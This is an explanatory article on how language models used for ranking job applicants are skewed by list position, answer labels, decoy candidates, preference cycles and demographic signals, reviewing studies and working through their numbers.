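Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in layers. Each layer updates every token's content with a mixture of other tokens' content, using weights called attention. In models that generate text, attention covers only the token itself and earlier tokens. If Calloway's resume comes first, Berger's second and Ostrow's third, the model can use the first two when it processes Ostrow's, but must process Calloway's without the others.

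Over many layers, backward-looking attention favours early text. Suppose each of the three resumes were a single token that divides its attention equally between itself and everything before it. After one layer, Ostrow's token contains one third of each resume. In the next layer it mixes the three tokens again, but Berger's token is already half Calloway, and Ostrow's own is one third Calloway. The shares after each layer are:

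| Layers | Calloway | Berger | Ostrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this happens even when attention is unequal. The influence of the token in place j on any later token after t layers is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for j > 1,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for later places. With enough layers, nearly all the influence belongs to the first token, regardless of what the text says.

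The proof covers a simplified network made up only of attention. In a hiring prompt, the first tokens also belong to the instructions and usually the job posting, so the theorem doesn't directly imply that the first resume will rank highest.

A second mechanism favours nearby text. Developers add a position encoding to give the model information about how far apart tokens are. The most common one, rotary position embedding or RoPE, rotates each token's numerical representation by an angle that grows with its position in the prompt. Attention between two tokens then depends partly on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between them. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) notes that this can make attention weaken with distance on average.

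In Du and Liu's lists, the fifteenth resume starts about 17,000 tokens after the end of the job posting. Du and Liu argue that distance weakens the connection between the two, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that this explains the results for late resumes in a trained model. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined Google's Gemma 7B and concluded that fading with distance is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. The model mostly used the slowest rotations, which change little over short distances. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these rotations carry meaning.

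Wu and colleagues also work out how the two forces combine. For a simple encoding in which attention fades at a fixed rate m per token, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

(number of routes through the layers) × e^(−mx).

The number of routes grows with distance, because information can pass through more tokens on the way, while the exponential term shrinks. Influence peaks at a distance of

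x = t / (eᵐ − 1).

For example, with t = 32 and m = 0.01, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back, or between two and three average resumes. More layers move the peak towards the start of the prompt, and faster fading moves it towards the end.

GLM-4-Plus's results dip in the middle of the list, whereas these two forces alone produce a single peak. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. They neglected the middle only when the match was always first or last in the training data. Large models may learn a similar pattern from real text, since important points often appear in the introduction and conclusion, but these experiments used artificial data.

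Newer theories attribute more of the effect to the architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a dip in the middle for an untrained network with no position encoding. Backward-looking attention favours the start, while the end benefits from residual connections, which carry each token's own content unchanged into the next layer alongside the mixture that attention produces. But only the final token gets the advantage at the end, and in a hiring prompt that token is usually part of the instructions rather than the last resume. Chowdhury describes the bias before training and does not argue that training can't overcome it.

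*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines attention, residual connections and position encoding in one theory. Its predictions closely match the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of models and datasets, with about 85% less error than simpler versions of the theory. This is good evidence that the architecture shapes how much influence each position has. It doesn't show how that influence affects the ranking of resumes, and a model could draw heavily on a resume and still rank it low.

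### Why the label matters

Label bias needs a different explanation, because models can favor the letter A wherever it appears. A model that answers with a letter has to choose the best option and then produce its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), researchers traced signals inside language models and altered some to see how the answer changed. Their results suggest that the model chooses an option before it reaches the point of answering, and only then connects that option to its letter.

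A learned preference for certain letters could interfere with that last step. Some letters may be more probable as the next token because the model saw them more often in similar places during training. When candidates are nearly tied, this difference could decide which one the model picks.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tests how much of the instability comes from such preferences. The researchers estimated each model's letter preferences from 5% of the questions and tested them on the rest. When reordering the options changed a model's answers, those answers leaned towards the letters it already favoured. Correcting for the preferences reduced this lean, but the models changed their answers almost as often as before. Letter preferences therefore explain much of the direction of the changes but little of how often they happen.

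### A model rebuilt to ignore order

Du and Liu tried to remove these causes by changing the model itself. Their redesign, called L3TR, has three main parts.

Under block attention, ordinary tokens in one resume can't access other resumes. The first ten tokens of each resume are exceptions and can exchange information across the prompt. One of the ten is an extra token that starts as an average of the whole resume. The model compares candidates through these few tokens.

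Local position encoding numbers each resume's tokens as if that resume came directly after the job posting. If the instructions and the posting take up 400 tokens and each resume takes up 1,214, the fifteenth resume would normally begin at token 17,397. Under local encoding, all fifteen resumes begin at token 401, so they are all equally far from the job posting.

Each training list contained four resumes with labels drawn at random from a large set. A resume's letter was therefore unrelated to its position or quality, so the model could not learn that A means first. The large set also prepared the model for lists of more than four resumes.

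Du and Liu fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B with and without these changes, then moved the approved resume to different positions in the list, with the labels shuffled. The gap in mean reciprocal rank between the best and worst positions was 0.208 with plain fine-tuning and only 0.014 with the changes.

Accuracy also rose. The next table removes one part of the redesign at a time.

| Version | Ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
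|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70% | 0.77 |
| Redesign without block attention | 52% | 0.63 |
| Redesign without local position encoding | 76% | 0.82 |
| Redesign without random labels | 77% | 0.82 |
| Full redesign | 80% | 0.84 |

Local position encoding without block attention was worse than no redesign. This may be because fifteen resumes with the same position numbers are hard to keep apart when every token can draw on all of them. The table shows how each part affected accuracy, but Du and Liu did not repeat the place test for each version, so it isn't clear which part did most to remove the bias.

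The full redesign ranked the approved resume first in 80% of lists, compared with 70% for the same small model fine-tuned to score resumes one at a time. This is a better argument for comparing resumes than GLM-4-Plus's six-point gain, because a resume's position in the list had little effect on the result. But the redesign achieves this by having the model read most of each resume in isolation, much as in individual scoring. Du and Liu note that cutting all attention between resumes would be almost equivalent to scoring them separately.

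Few employers could use this method directly, because it requires changing how attention and position numbers work inside the model and then retraining it. A company could do this with an open model and a record of past matches, but not with a commercial model to which it can only send prompts. Du and Liu also tested corrections that need just a different prompt order or the model's output probabilities, but these raised the redesigned model's first-choice rate by only about one point.

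### Long lists in newer tests

No published study appears to have tested a resume in different positions in a list of fifteen or more using a leading commercial model from 2026. The newest hiring tests use only four resumes, too few to have much of a middle. In one of these tests, by Roy and colleagues, the strongest resume did best in last place. The pattern can differ even with three candidates, as GPT-4o-mini favored the middle one in the study by Yin and colleagues.

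Recent tests with longer lists use films, books and search results. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) asked three small open models to rank lists of films and books according to a user's past choices. Each list appeared in 20 random orders. They read the rankings from the models' output probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking, and any differences came from the order of the list.

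Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. For lists of 25, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, so two rankings of the same items disagreed, on average, on 15% to 21% of pairs, or 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs in each list.

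Bito and colleagues also checked how often an item reached the top five from each starting place. Without position bias, an item would have a 20% chance from any place in a list of 25. On the film lists, Llama 3.2 3B favoured later places over earlier ones, unlike the small model in Du and Liu's test. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved one film through a list while keeping the others fixed. The film ranked best when it started a little before the middle, and worse when it started at either end. For films that were not relevant to the user, the average rank varied by 3.09 places depending on where the film started. Neglect of the middle is therefore common in long lists, but not universal.

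Rankings can be unstable even when the curve is flat. One correction that Bito and colleagues tested made the top-five chances more even across places, but tau fell below 0.13 in every experiment, meaning that different orders produced almost unrelated rankings. An applicant's rank would therefore have depended largely on the shuffle.

Tests on search results can also make a model that favours early places look more accurate than it is, because the most relevant documents usually start near the top. *ResRank* (2026) introduces a ranking model whose average quality score fell by more than 6 points when the researchers reversed that order. A random order gave results in between. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) therefore tests its models on both the original order and a shuffled one. Only the shuffled result is of much use for judging how a model would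 rank applications sorted by date.

Some trained ranking models still perform well when the input order changes. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) describes one that ranks 50 passages at once. Shuffling them lowered the share of relevant passages in its top three by at most 3.4 percentage points, and the researchers call the model robust. Its tau across orders was 0.638, almost the same as the 0.636 that Bito and colleagues report for Llama on 25 films and treat as a sign of inconsistency. Both descriptions can be right, because a model may keep the best few items near the top while much of the order below them changes. An employer with three interview slots needs the top three to be stable, while one who rejects the bottom half needs the middle of the ranking to be stable.

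How much a model reasons before it answers may also affect order effects. Wadi and Ma (2026) had five models act as shopping agents that chose which products on a list to inspect before making a selection. Over 7,000 sessions, the models were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work for longer, reduced this bias in every model that showed it. A recruiting agent that opens applications from a list could also skip those in the middle, and those applicants would be rejected without the model reading their resumes.

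## How weaker candidates in the pool change who wins

Unlike shuffling the list, a new application changes who is in the pool. Suppose the model prefers Calloway to Berger for the water utility job, and then someone similar to Berger but slightly worse applies. Nobody should hire the newcomer while Berger is available. If the newcomer's arrival makes the model switch to Berger, Calloway loses the job because of someone who was never a serious contender.

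### What adding a candidate should leave alone

Choice theory, the formal study of how people choose among options, has two rules about adding a candidate to the pool. Under regularity, the addition must not raise anyone else's chance of winning. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is stricter, the ratio between two candidates' chances must stay the same whoever else applies.

Suppose the model picks Calloway and Berger half the time each, and then the newcomer joins.

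| New chances: Calloway / Berger / newcomer | Regularity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| 45% / 45% / 10% | holds | holds |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | holds | fails |
| 35% / 55% / 10% | fails | fails |

In the second row, the newcomer takes votes only from Berger, whom he resembles, which seems reasonable. Independence can also produce odd results. If Berger's resume enters the pool twice and all three resumes keep equal chances, Berger's combined chance rises from a half to two thirds. So breaking independence isn't necessarily a flaw in a model. The third row is harder to defend, because Berger gains from the arrival of someone worse than him.

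### The nurse and the decoy

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested regularity on 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One prompt has the model act as a recruiter hiring a nurse and states that clinical decision-making and patient care are equally important.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
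| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy has less experience than the target in both areas, but more patient-care experience than the competitor. Psychologists found in 1982 that shoppers choose the target more often when such a decoy is present, which they call the attraction effect. A 1996 study found the same effect in hiring decisions.

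The model had to choose one candidate and reply with only a letter. Valkanova and Yordanov measured

bias = P(target wins, with the decoy present) − P(target wins, without the decoy).

Under regularity, this can never be above zero.

The results are averages over all six orders of the three candidates, because the order and the letters strongly affected the choice. In one order for the nurse job, GPT-4 almost never picked the target without the decoy and almost always picked it with the decoy. Position could explain that jump, since adding a third candidate can move the other two. Across all six orders, however, the target and the competitor appear in each position equally often. A model that chose purely by position would pick the target half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three, for a bias of −17 percentage points. Position bias alone therefore can't produce a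 positive average.

The average was positive for GPT-3.5 in all six occupations: nurse, welder, house cleaner, software developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. GPT-4 gave 100 answers in each order, and its average was positive and statistically significant in every occupation except mechanical engineer. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, the more capable model.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 preferred the target all along, and that the third candidate merely weakened the position effect that had hidden this preference. Yin and colleagues found that a model can prefer one candidate and still split its choices evenly across orders.

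### Moving the decoy

The second experiment makes a hidden preference for the target an unlikely explanation. Valkanova and Yordanov gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications, with experience ranging from one to eight years. When the third candidate was worse than the competitor on both counts but not worse than the target on both, the competitor gained. A hidden preference would have helped the target in that case too. Third candidates who were worse than both rivals on both counts had little effect.

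The engineering job, which called for a degree and experience with design software, was also less of an exception than it seemed. The target had a PhD and three years of experience, the competitor a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy a master's degree and two years. GPT-4 showed no bias with this decoy, but it did when the decoy also had a PhD. The pattern was similar across occupations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though anyone who tries dozens of positions will find a few that work by chance. For jobs that required a degree, the effect was strongest when the decoy and the target had the same degree.

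*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that choosing by rank on each attribute can produce the attraction effect, in which adding a worse candidate helps the target. Without the decoy, each nurse ranks first in one area and second in the other, so both have a rank total of 3. The decoy has five years of patient care, more than the competitor, so the competitor drops to third in that area. The competitor's total rises to 4 while the target's stays at 3, leaving the target with the better total. The paper is theoretical and does not test language models, and nobody has shown that GPT-4 works this way.

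In a related pattern called the compromise effect, a balanced candidate is chosen more often when someone more extreme joins the pool. If the third nurse has one year of clinical decision-making and eight of patient care, the target becomes the middle candidate in both areas. All three nurses then have a rank total of 4, so ranks don't explain why GPT-4 chose the target more often. GPT-3.5 showed this pattern less clearly. When the newcomer was the balanced one, the target's chance of being chosen fell sharply. That doesn't violate regularity, because a balanced newcomer is a reasonable choice.

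Even a candidate the employer cannot hire may affect who is chosen. Valkanova and Yordanov added "phantom" candidates who were better than the target but had no work permit. These phantoms often helped the target too, though less consistently than ordinary decoys did. Leaving ineligible applicants in the prompt may therefore change which of the others the model chooses.

### The decoy's gender and a warning that failed

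In a third experiment, the target and the competitor had opposite genders, indicated only by "his" or "her", and the decoy could be either gender. With GPT-3.5, the decoy generally helped the target only when the two had the same gender. Male targets gained from almost any decoy, whereas a male decoy lowered a female target's chance of being chosen in two of the six occupations. GPT-4 showed no significant difference overall. In half of the occupations the decoy's gender made no difference, and in the other half its effect depended on whether men or women dominate the occupation.

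Valkanova and Yordanov also tried warning the models with a long explanation of the decoy effect, an example, and advice to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any who were worse than another on every count. This did not significantly change the average bias in either model. GPT-4's bias shrank or reversed for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but grew slightly for other jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

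These tests compare averages over six occupations, so they could easily miss a moderate improvement. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out the pairwise comparisons that the warning recommended. A model that reasons before answering might make better use of the advice.

### Applying twice

If a decoy helps the candidate it resembles, applicants have a reason to supply their own. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that someone could submit a real CV and a weaker, fake one. The nurse with three and six years could send a second CV under another name, with two and five. The fake has to be worse than the real CV in every area but still beat the rivals in at least one, so small cuts are safer than large ones. If many people did this, recruiters would face a larger pool of lower average quality.

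Decoys can also arise by accident. An employer's database may hold a candidate's CV from last year alongside the current one, and the old version is usually worse in every respect.

The trick works only if both CVs are in the same prompt. If a program divides N CVs at random into groups of g, the chance that the two share a group is (g − 1) / (N − 1). For 100 CVs, that is 19% with groups of 20 and 2% with groups of three. If the whole pool fits in one prompt, as it increasingly does, the chance is 100%. If the model scores each CV separately, the second CV can't change anyone else's score.

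### Evidence from newer models

The hiring experiment tested models that are now outdated. It also used invented candidates with two qualifications each, and real resumes are much harder to rank. No published study appears to have repeated it with full resumes or on a model released since 2024.

Related tests suggest that the problem continued after GPT-4. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, as well as two effects in which an added option hurts the one it resembles. Bösch (2025) found that decoys shifted the product choices of AI agents that operate websites and apps, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026).

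The largest recent test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), found a different pattern in about 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that gives each option on a list a probability. Most of the tasks involved identifying what a customer's message was about. Jev first scored the right label and its strongest rival, then scored them again with a third label added. Every kind of added label changed the odds between the first two by more than random variation could explain. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically shifted the odds enough to turn an even split into about 55 to 45.

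But adding a label similar to the wrong answer drew support away from that answer, the opposite of attraction. In the closer contests, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer cut the original's share from 34% to 24%, while the paraphrase got 12%. An applicant who sent such a model two nearly identical CVs would gain less than two percentage points in total. This is only indirect evidence about hiring, because one label can't be worse than another on every count, as a candidate can.

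Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a different kind of irrelevant context on 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They varied the setting of a purchase, such as a specialty shop's page or a list sorted by price. Prompts that suggested a treat made the average model choose the premium product more than twice as often as prompts that suggested a routine purchase. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. The experiment included no decoys, but its results give little reason to assume that newer models are unaffected by irrelevant context.

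### Does the pool carry real information?

Someone who favours comparison can reply that a model should pay attention to the pool. For example, the utility's advertisement asks for familiarity with maintenance software without saying how much. A recruiter who reads thirty applications learns what is normal for the job, which a single resume can't show, and may reasonably revise an opinion of the first few.

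The results for Jev support this reply. When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, added labels no longer affected the others, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. The alternatives probably helped it pick out the distinctions that mattered. GLM-4-Plus also ranked real resumes somewhat better when given the whole list.

The prompt specifies that the two qualifications are equally important, which also rules out inferences from a dominated decoy. Like the target, the nurse's decoy has more patient care than clinical decision-making. Without that instruction, a model could infer that this profile is normal for nurses and favour the target, or equally that clinical experience is scarce and favour the competitor, who has the most.

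The reply fails completely in two cases. A decoy's gender is irrelevant to how much experience a nurse needs, yet it affected GPT-3.5's choices. A fake second CV gives no information about the other applicants, because it doesn't describe a real one. The reply is stronger when the applications are honest and the advertisement is vague, but an employer who knows what is normal for the job can put that in the prompt without showing the model any other candidates.

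### When the choices form a circle

Pairwise prompts contain only two resumes, so a third can't act as a decoy inside the prompt. The pool can still affect the winner when the program combines the answers. This happens when the choices form a preference cycle, in which Calloway beats Berger, Berger beats Ostrow, and Ostrow beats Calloway.

Suppose a model ranks Calloway above Berger, Berger above Ostrow, and Ostrow above Calloway when it compares them in pairs. A program might run a knockout, in which two candidates meet and the winner faces the third. Whoever sits out the first round then gets the job. For example, if Calloway meets Berger first, Calloway wins and then loses to Ostrow. If the program instead compares every pair and counts wins, each candidate has one, so the tie-breaking rule decides. If Ostrow had never applied, Calloway would have won outright under either method.

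If coin tosses decided the three comparisons among A, B and C, they would produce a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are circular. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare chatbot answers in both orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices formed a cycle in 21% to 23% of sets of three chatbots, close to the coin-toss rate. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality and 8% when they were similar.

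Even a low rate of cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, can affect many decisions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one. The highest rate for a single document was 30%. A pool of 100 applicants contains 161,700 possible sets of three, so a rate of 1% would mean about 1,600 cycles.

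Gupta and Kumar also compared five ways of turning the choices into a ranking and found that none consistently agreed best with human ratings. Where the methods differed, the gap was equivalent to reversing one pair out of 28. This offers limited reassurance for hiring, because each ranking combined results from all 30 documents. An employer filling one vacancy has only one pool, so cycles in the choices can't average out across pools.

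Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied a task closer to hiring, in which three small open models ranked people by their need for housing or emergency care. If a model has one underlying ranking and mainly makes mistakes between people ranked close together, the share of triples that form cycles should fall quickly as the pool grows, because most triples then contain people who are far apart in the ranking. But the share stayed roughly constant, so the models may have contradicted themselves about people with quite different needs. Position bias could explain part of this, because the program showed each pair only once, in a random order.

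Order and labels don't explain all cycles, however. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Inconsistencies remained when they held the wording and order fixed and gave the options random labels, and random error around a single ranking could not explain them. They propose that a model often draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a hiring model used these three equally often:

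- Calloway, Berger, Ostrow
- Berger, Ostrow, Calloway
- Ostrow, Calloway, Berger

Calloway would then beat Berger, Berger would beat Ostrow, and Ostrow would beat Calloway, each two times in three. Repeating the comparisons would only make this cycle clearer.

Newer commercial models also have this problem. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had GPT-5.2 and four other models judge which of two moral violations was worse, with seven kinds of violation in each set. A single ranking fitted all the majority choices in 36 of 60 sets, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging each model's answers over all its sets made four of the five models appear to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, including GPT-5.2, the averaged ranking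 matched none of the rankings from individual sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

Before ranking a large pool, an employer can check for cycles by comparing every pair in a small sample, as Pokharel and colleagues recommend. Their tests used 30 people, which required 435 comparisons. If many triples form cycles, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't make the judgments consistent. A low number of cycles doesn't show that the model is fair, because a model can always rank one group below another without producing any cycles.

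## Does comparison make gender, ethnicity and other signals count for more?

A model can favour one group of applicants over another whether it compares them or scores them one at a time. Rozado tested whether signals of gender or ethnicity carry more weight in comparisons by having 22 models, all from early 2025 or before, judge the same resumes both ways.

### The same resumes, compared and scored

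Thirteen language models wrote ten resumes and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For every job description, Rozado drew two resumes from the same profession, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and asked which candidate was better qualified. A second prompt swapped the names. Each resume appeared once under each gender, so any overall preference for men or women had to come from the names. The full experiment consisted of 30,800 choices (22 models × 700 job descriptions × 2 prompts), and only 0.4% of the answers were unusable.

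Further experiments changed the signals or the format. The average scores in the last row come from an earlier account, *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025).

| What the model saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Two resumes with names | women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Names and a gender field | women chosen 58.9% |
| "Candidate A" for every man, "Candidate B" for every woman | A chosen 52.3% |
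| The same labels, alternated between men and women | men and women chosen equally often |
| Pronouns after one candidate's name | candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% |
| One resume at a time, scored from 1 to 10 | women 8.65, men 8.61 |

All 22 models chose women significantly more often than men. As a group, the models favored women in every profession, and the difference was significant in all but carpentry. Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently less biased. The preference was stronger in professions where more American workers are women (a correlation of 0.48), which suggests that stereotypes about jobs play some part.

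Women's share exceeded men's by 13.8 percentage points. By the same arithmetic as in the swap test, the woman must have won with both resumes in at least 14 of every 100 pairs. Rozado calls the effect small to medium, with a Cohen's h of 0.28 between the women's rate and the men's. Between the women's rate and 50%, h is 0.14, below Cohen's guideline for a small effect. Order mattered more than gender, as it usually did in Yin and colleagues' tests. The first candidate won 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured that position. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second.

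Replacing the names with labels introduced a slight label bias. Twelve models significantly favoured A and two favoured B. Once Rozado alternated the labels, men and women won equally often. This result was almost guaranteed, because the models had no information about gender and each resume stood equally often for a man and a woman. The test confirms that the names caused the preference, but it doesn't show that hiding names would be enough to prevent it with real resumes, which contain other clues to gender.

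Adding "he/him" or "she/her" to a resume helped men and women alike, so models can also respond to details that have nothing to do with the job. Rozado did not score resumes with and without pronouns one at a time, so this experiment can't show whether comparison increased the effect.

The gap in individual scores was only 0.04 points out of 10. Rozado reports a Cohen's d of 0.09 (the gap divided by a standard deviation) and calls it negligible. The gap was highly significant for all models together (t = 16.14) but not significant for any single model. These results are inconsistent if both tests used the same pairs. With 22 equally large sets of scores, a combined t of 16.14 requires some model to have a t of at least 16.14 / √22, or about 3.4, which would have been significant. The tests for single models may have used fewer data points, or one of the figures may be wrong.

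### What the score gap predicts

Win percentages and points on a scale are different units, so 56.9% and 0.04 can't be compared directly. One way to connect them is to calculate how often women would win if the model chose whichever candidate it would score higher.

Suppose d refers to paired differences, meaning the woman's score minus the man's in each pair. The published figures fit this reading, because t = d × √n, and 16.14 / √30,800 is 0.092. Suppose also that the differences follow a normal distribution. The woman then scores higher with probability

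Φ(0.09) ≈ 0.536,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The predicted win rate is about 54%. On these assumptions, forced choice alone would explain about half of the distance between 50% and 56.9%.

If d were instead calculated from the spread of individual scores, and the two scores in a pair were independent, the prediction would be Φ(0.09 / √2), or 52.5%. That would leave an even larger difference to be explained by comparison.

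But whole-number scores are far from normally distributed, because many pairs tie. A gap of 0.04 and a d of 0.092 imply that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. If the scores in a pair never differ by more than one point, about 19% of pairs get different scores. The woman scores higher in about 11.5% of pairs, the man in 7.5%, and 81% tie. Splitting the ties equally gives women 52% of the wins.

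Those ties may hide small differences. If the model rounds an exact judgment to a whole number, candidates at 8.2 and 8.4 get the same score, while candidates at 8.4 and 8.6 get different ones. If the exact judgments are spread evenly between whole numbers, two candidates 0.2 points apart would get different scores 20% of the time. The share of pairs with different scores would then equal the average distance between the exact judgments, which here would be 0.19 points.

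For a normal distribution, that average distance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24. A lead of 0.04 points is then 0.17 standard deviations, which predicts a win rate of Φ(0.17), or about 57%, almost exactly what Rozado found. The match is partly luck, because the published averages are rounded to two decimals. The true gap could be from 0.03 to 0.05, which gives predictions from 55% to 59%.

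The calculation shows that a negligible score gap and a clear majority of wins can come from the same preference, but it doesn't prove that rounding explains the result. It treats 22 models as one and ignores random variation and order. It also assumes that each difference is between two rivals. If Rozado instead compared the same resume under two names, the scores of different resumes would vary more and the predicted rate would be lower.

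### When only a few places are open

An employer who scores applicants individually also has to use the scores to choose among them, and a small gap between groups can grow then too. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but one group averages 0.1 standard deviations higher.

| Share of applicants selected | Favoured group | Other group | Favoured group's advantage |
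|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 8% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.13% | 0.87% | 31% |

As the employer becomes more selective, the gap in selection rates shrinks in percentage points, but the favoured group's relative advantage grows. With one place for every hundred applicants, a member of that group is 31% more likely to be selected, although the groups' average scores barely differ.

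Real scores don't follow such a neat pattern, so the average gap can be a very poor guide. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested this with ten small and medium-sized open models in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* Each model judged one resume at a time for four jobs, and the resume's score was the probability the model gave to "yes". They then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection, each with eight candidates competing for one to five places. The candidates were a man and a woman with names typical of each of four groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic).

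The correlation between a group's average score gap with white men and its selection gap with them was 0.13, which chance could explain. It stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 however many places were open. An auditor who looked only at average scores could therefore choose a model with larger selection gaps, believing it was fairer.

The trouble came from the scores. Most resumes scored high, but a few scored very low, which strongly affected the averages without affecting who came first. For example, one invented model gives Calloway 0.91 and Berger 0.90 every time, so Calloway always gets the job even though their averages differ by only 0.01. A second invented model always gives Calloway 0.90, and gives Berger 0.91 nine times in ten and 0.41 the other time. Berger's average is 0.86, so the model appears to favour Calloway, but Berger gets the job 90% of the time.

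The average gap was misleading for resumes, but it predicted selection well (with a correlation of 0.89) in another test with student essays, where the scores were less skewed.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend a measure called the rank-biserial correlation, which looks at all pairs made up of one candidate from each group:

RB = (share of pairs in which group A's candidate scores higher) − (share in which group B's candidate scores higher)

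For resumes, the measure's correlation with the selection gap was 0.86. Like a forced choice, the measure counts only who is ahead and ignores by how much, so it puts Rozado's two formats on one scale. Forced choice gives 0.569 − 0.431, or 0.14. Individual scoring gives about 0.115 − 0.075, or 0.04, assuming, as estimated above, that 81% of pairs tie. Forced choice still shows the larger preference, but much of the contrast between "negligible" and 56.9% comes from measuring the two formats differently.

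### Rankings that disagree with scores

Other studies have used both formats, and some of their results are harder to explain by rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score invented freelance developers and found almost no average effect of names. Compared with a European man's name, a European woman's name added 0.002 points out of 10 and an Arabic man's name added 0.001, and neither difference was significant.

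They then drew random groups of three profiles and had the model rank each group for the same project. Skill match became by far the strongest influence, while experience and reputation on the platform counted for much less. Names suggesting gender or ethnicity counted for more, as did education, the prestige of previous employers and experience in the client's industry.

To compare the formats, Hoffmann and colleagues turned each coefficient β (the effect of one attribute on the model's judgment) into a share of the total:

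weight of attribute k = |βₖ| / (sum of |β| over all attributes)

Because the shares add up to 100%, the fall in experience and reputation automatically raises the shares of everything else. This can't explain a large gain for names, since a share that starts near zero stays near zero when the total shrinks somewhat. Random error can explain such a gain, because the formula drops the minus signs and so counts errors in either direction as weight. Dropping the signs also hides whether women or men gained in the ranking.

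Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that names help the model separate candidates who are otherwise similar. But few profiles in a group would have been nearly identical. The profiles covered every combination of three levels of skill match, three of experience, five daily rates, five levels of reputation and two work locations, so two random profiles match on all five only about once in 450 pairs. Different profiles could still be worth about the same overall, such as one with more experience and one with better skills, and the model might then use the name to choose between them.

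The paper calls this analysis preliminary. It covers a single model from early 2025, and the appendix repeats the scoring prompt where the ranking prompt should be, so the exact ranking instruction is unclear. The result justifies testing other models, but it is weak evidence about how much comparison amplifies demographic signals.

The individual scores weren't fully neutral either. When a profile matched the project in every respect, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. But a lack of experience lowered scores by 0.071 points less for candidates with Arabic names than for European men. Opposite effects like these can average out to nearly zero. For writers of search-engine content, the only other occupation tested, women scored significantly lower on average even when the model was given one profile at a time.

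Scores and rankings gave opposite results in *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which added signals of race or gender to real resumes from ten fields. Five models from 2024 scored each resume from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and achievements. The models also ranked resumes in groups of five, one for each race, and in pairs, one for each gender.

Averaged over the ten fields, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored resumes with women's names 0.06 points higher than those with men's. When an experience associated with one gender was the signal instead of a name, women scored 0.09 points higher. But in the rankings, men's average place was 1.11 and women's was 1.89. Each ranking had only two places, so the man must have come first in 89% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave women slightly higher scores but ranked the man first in 63% of pairs.

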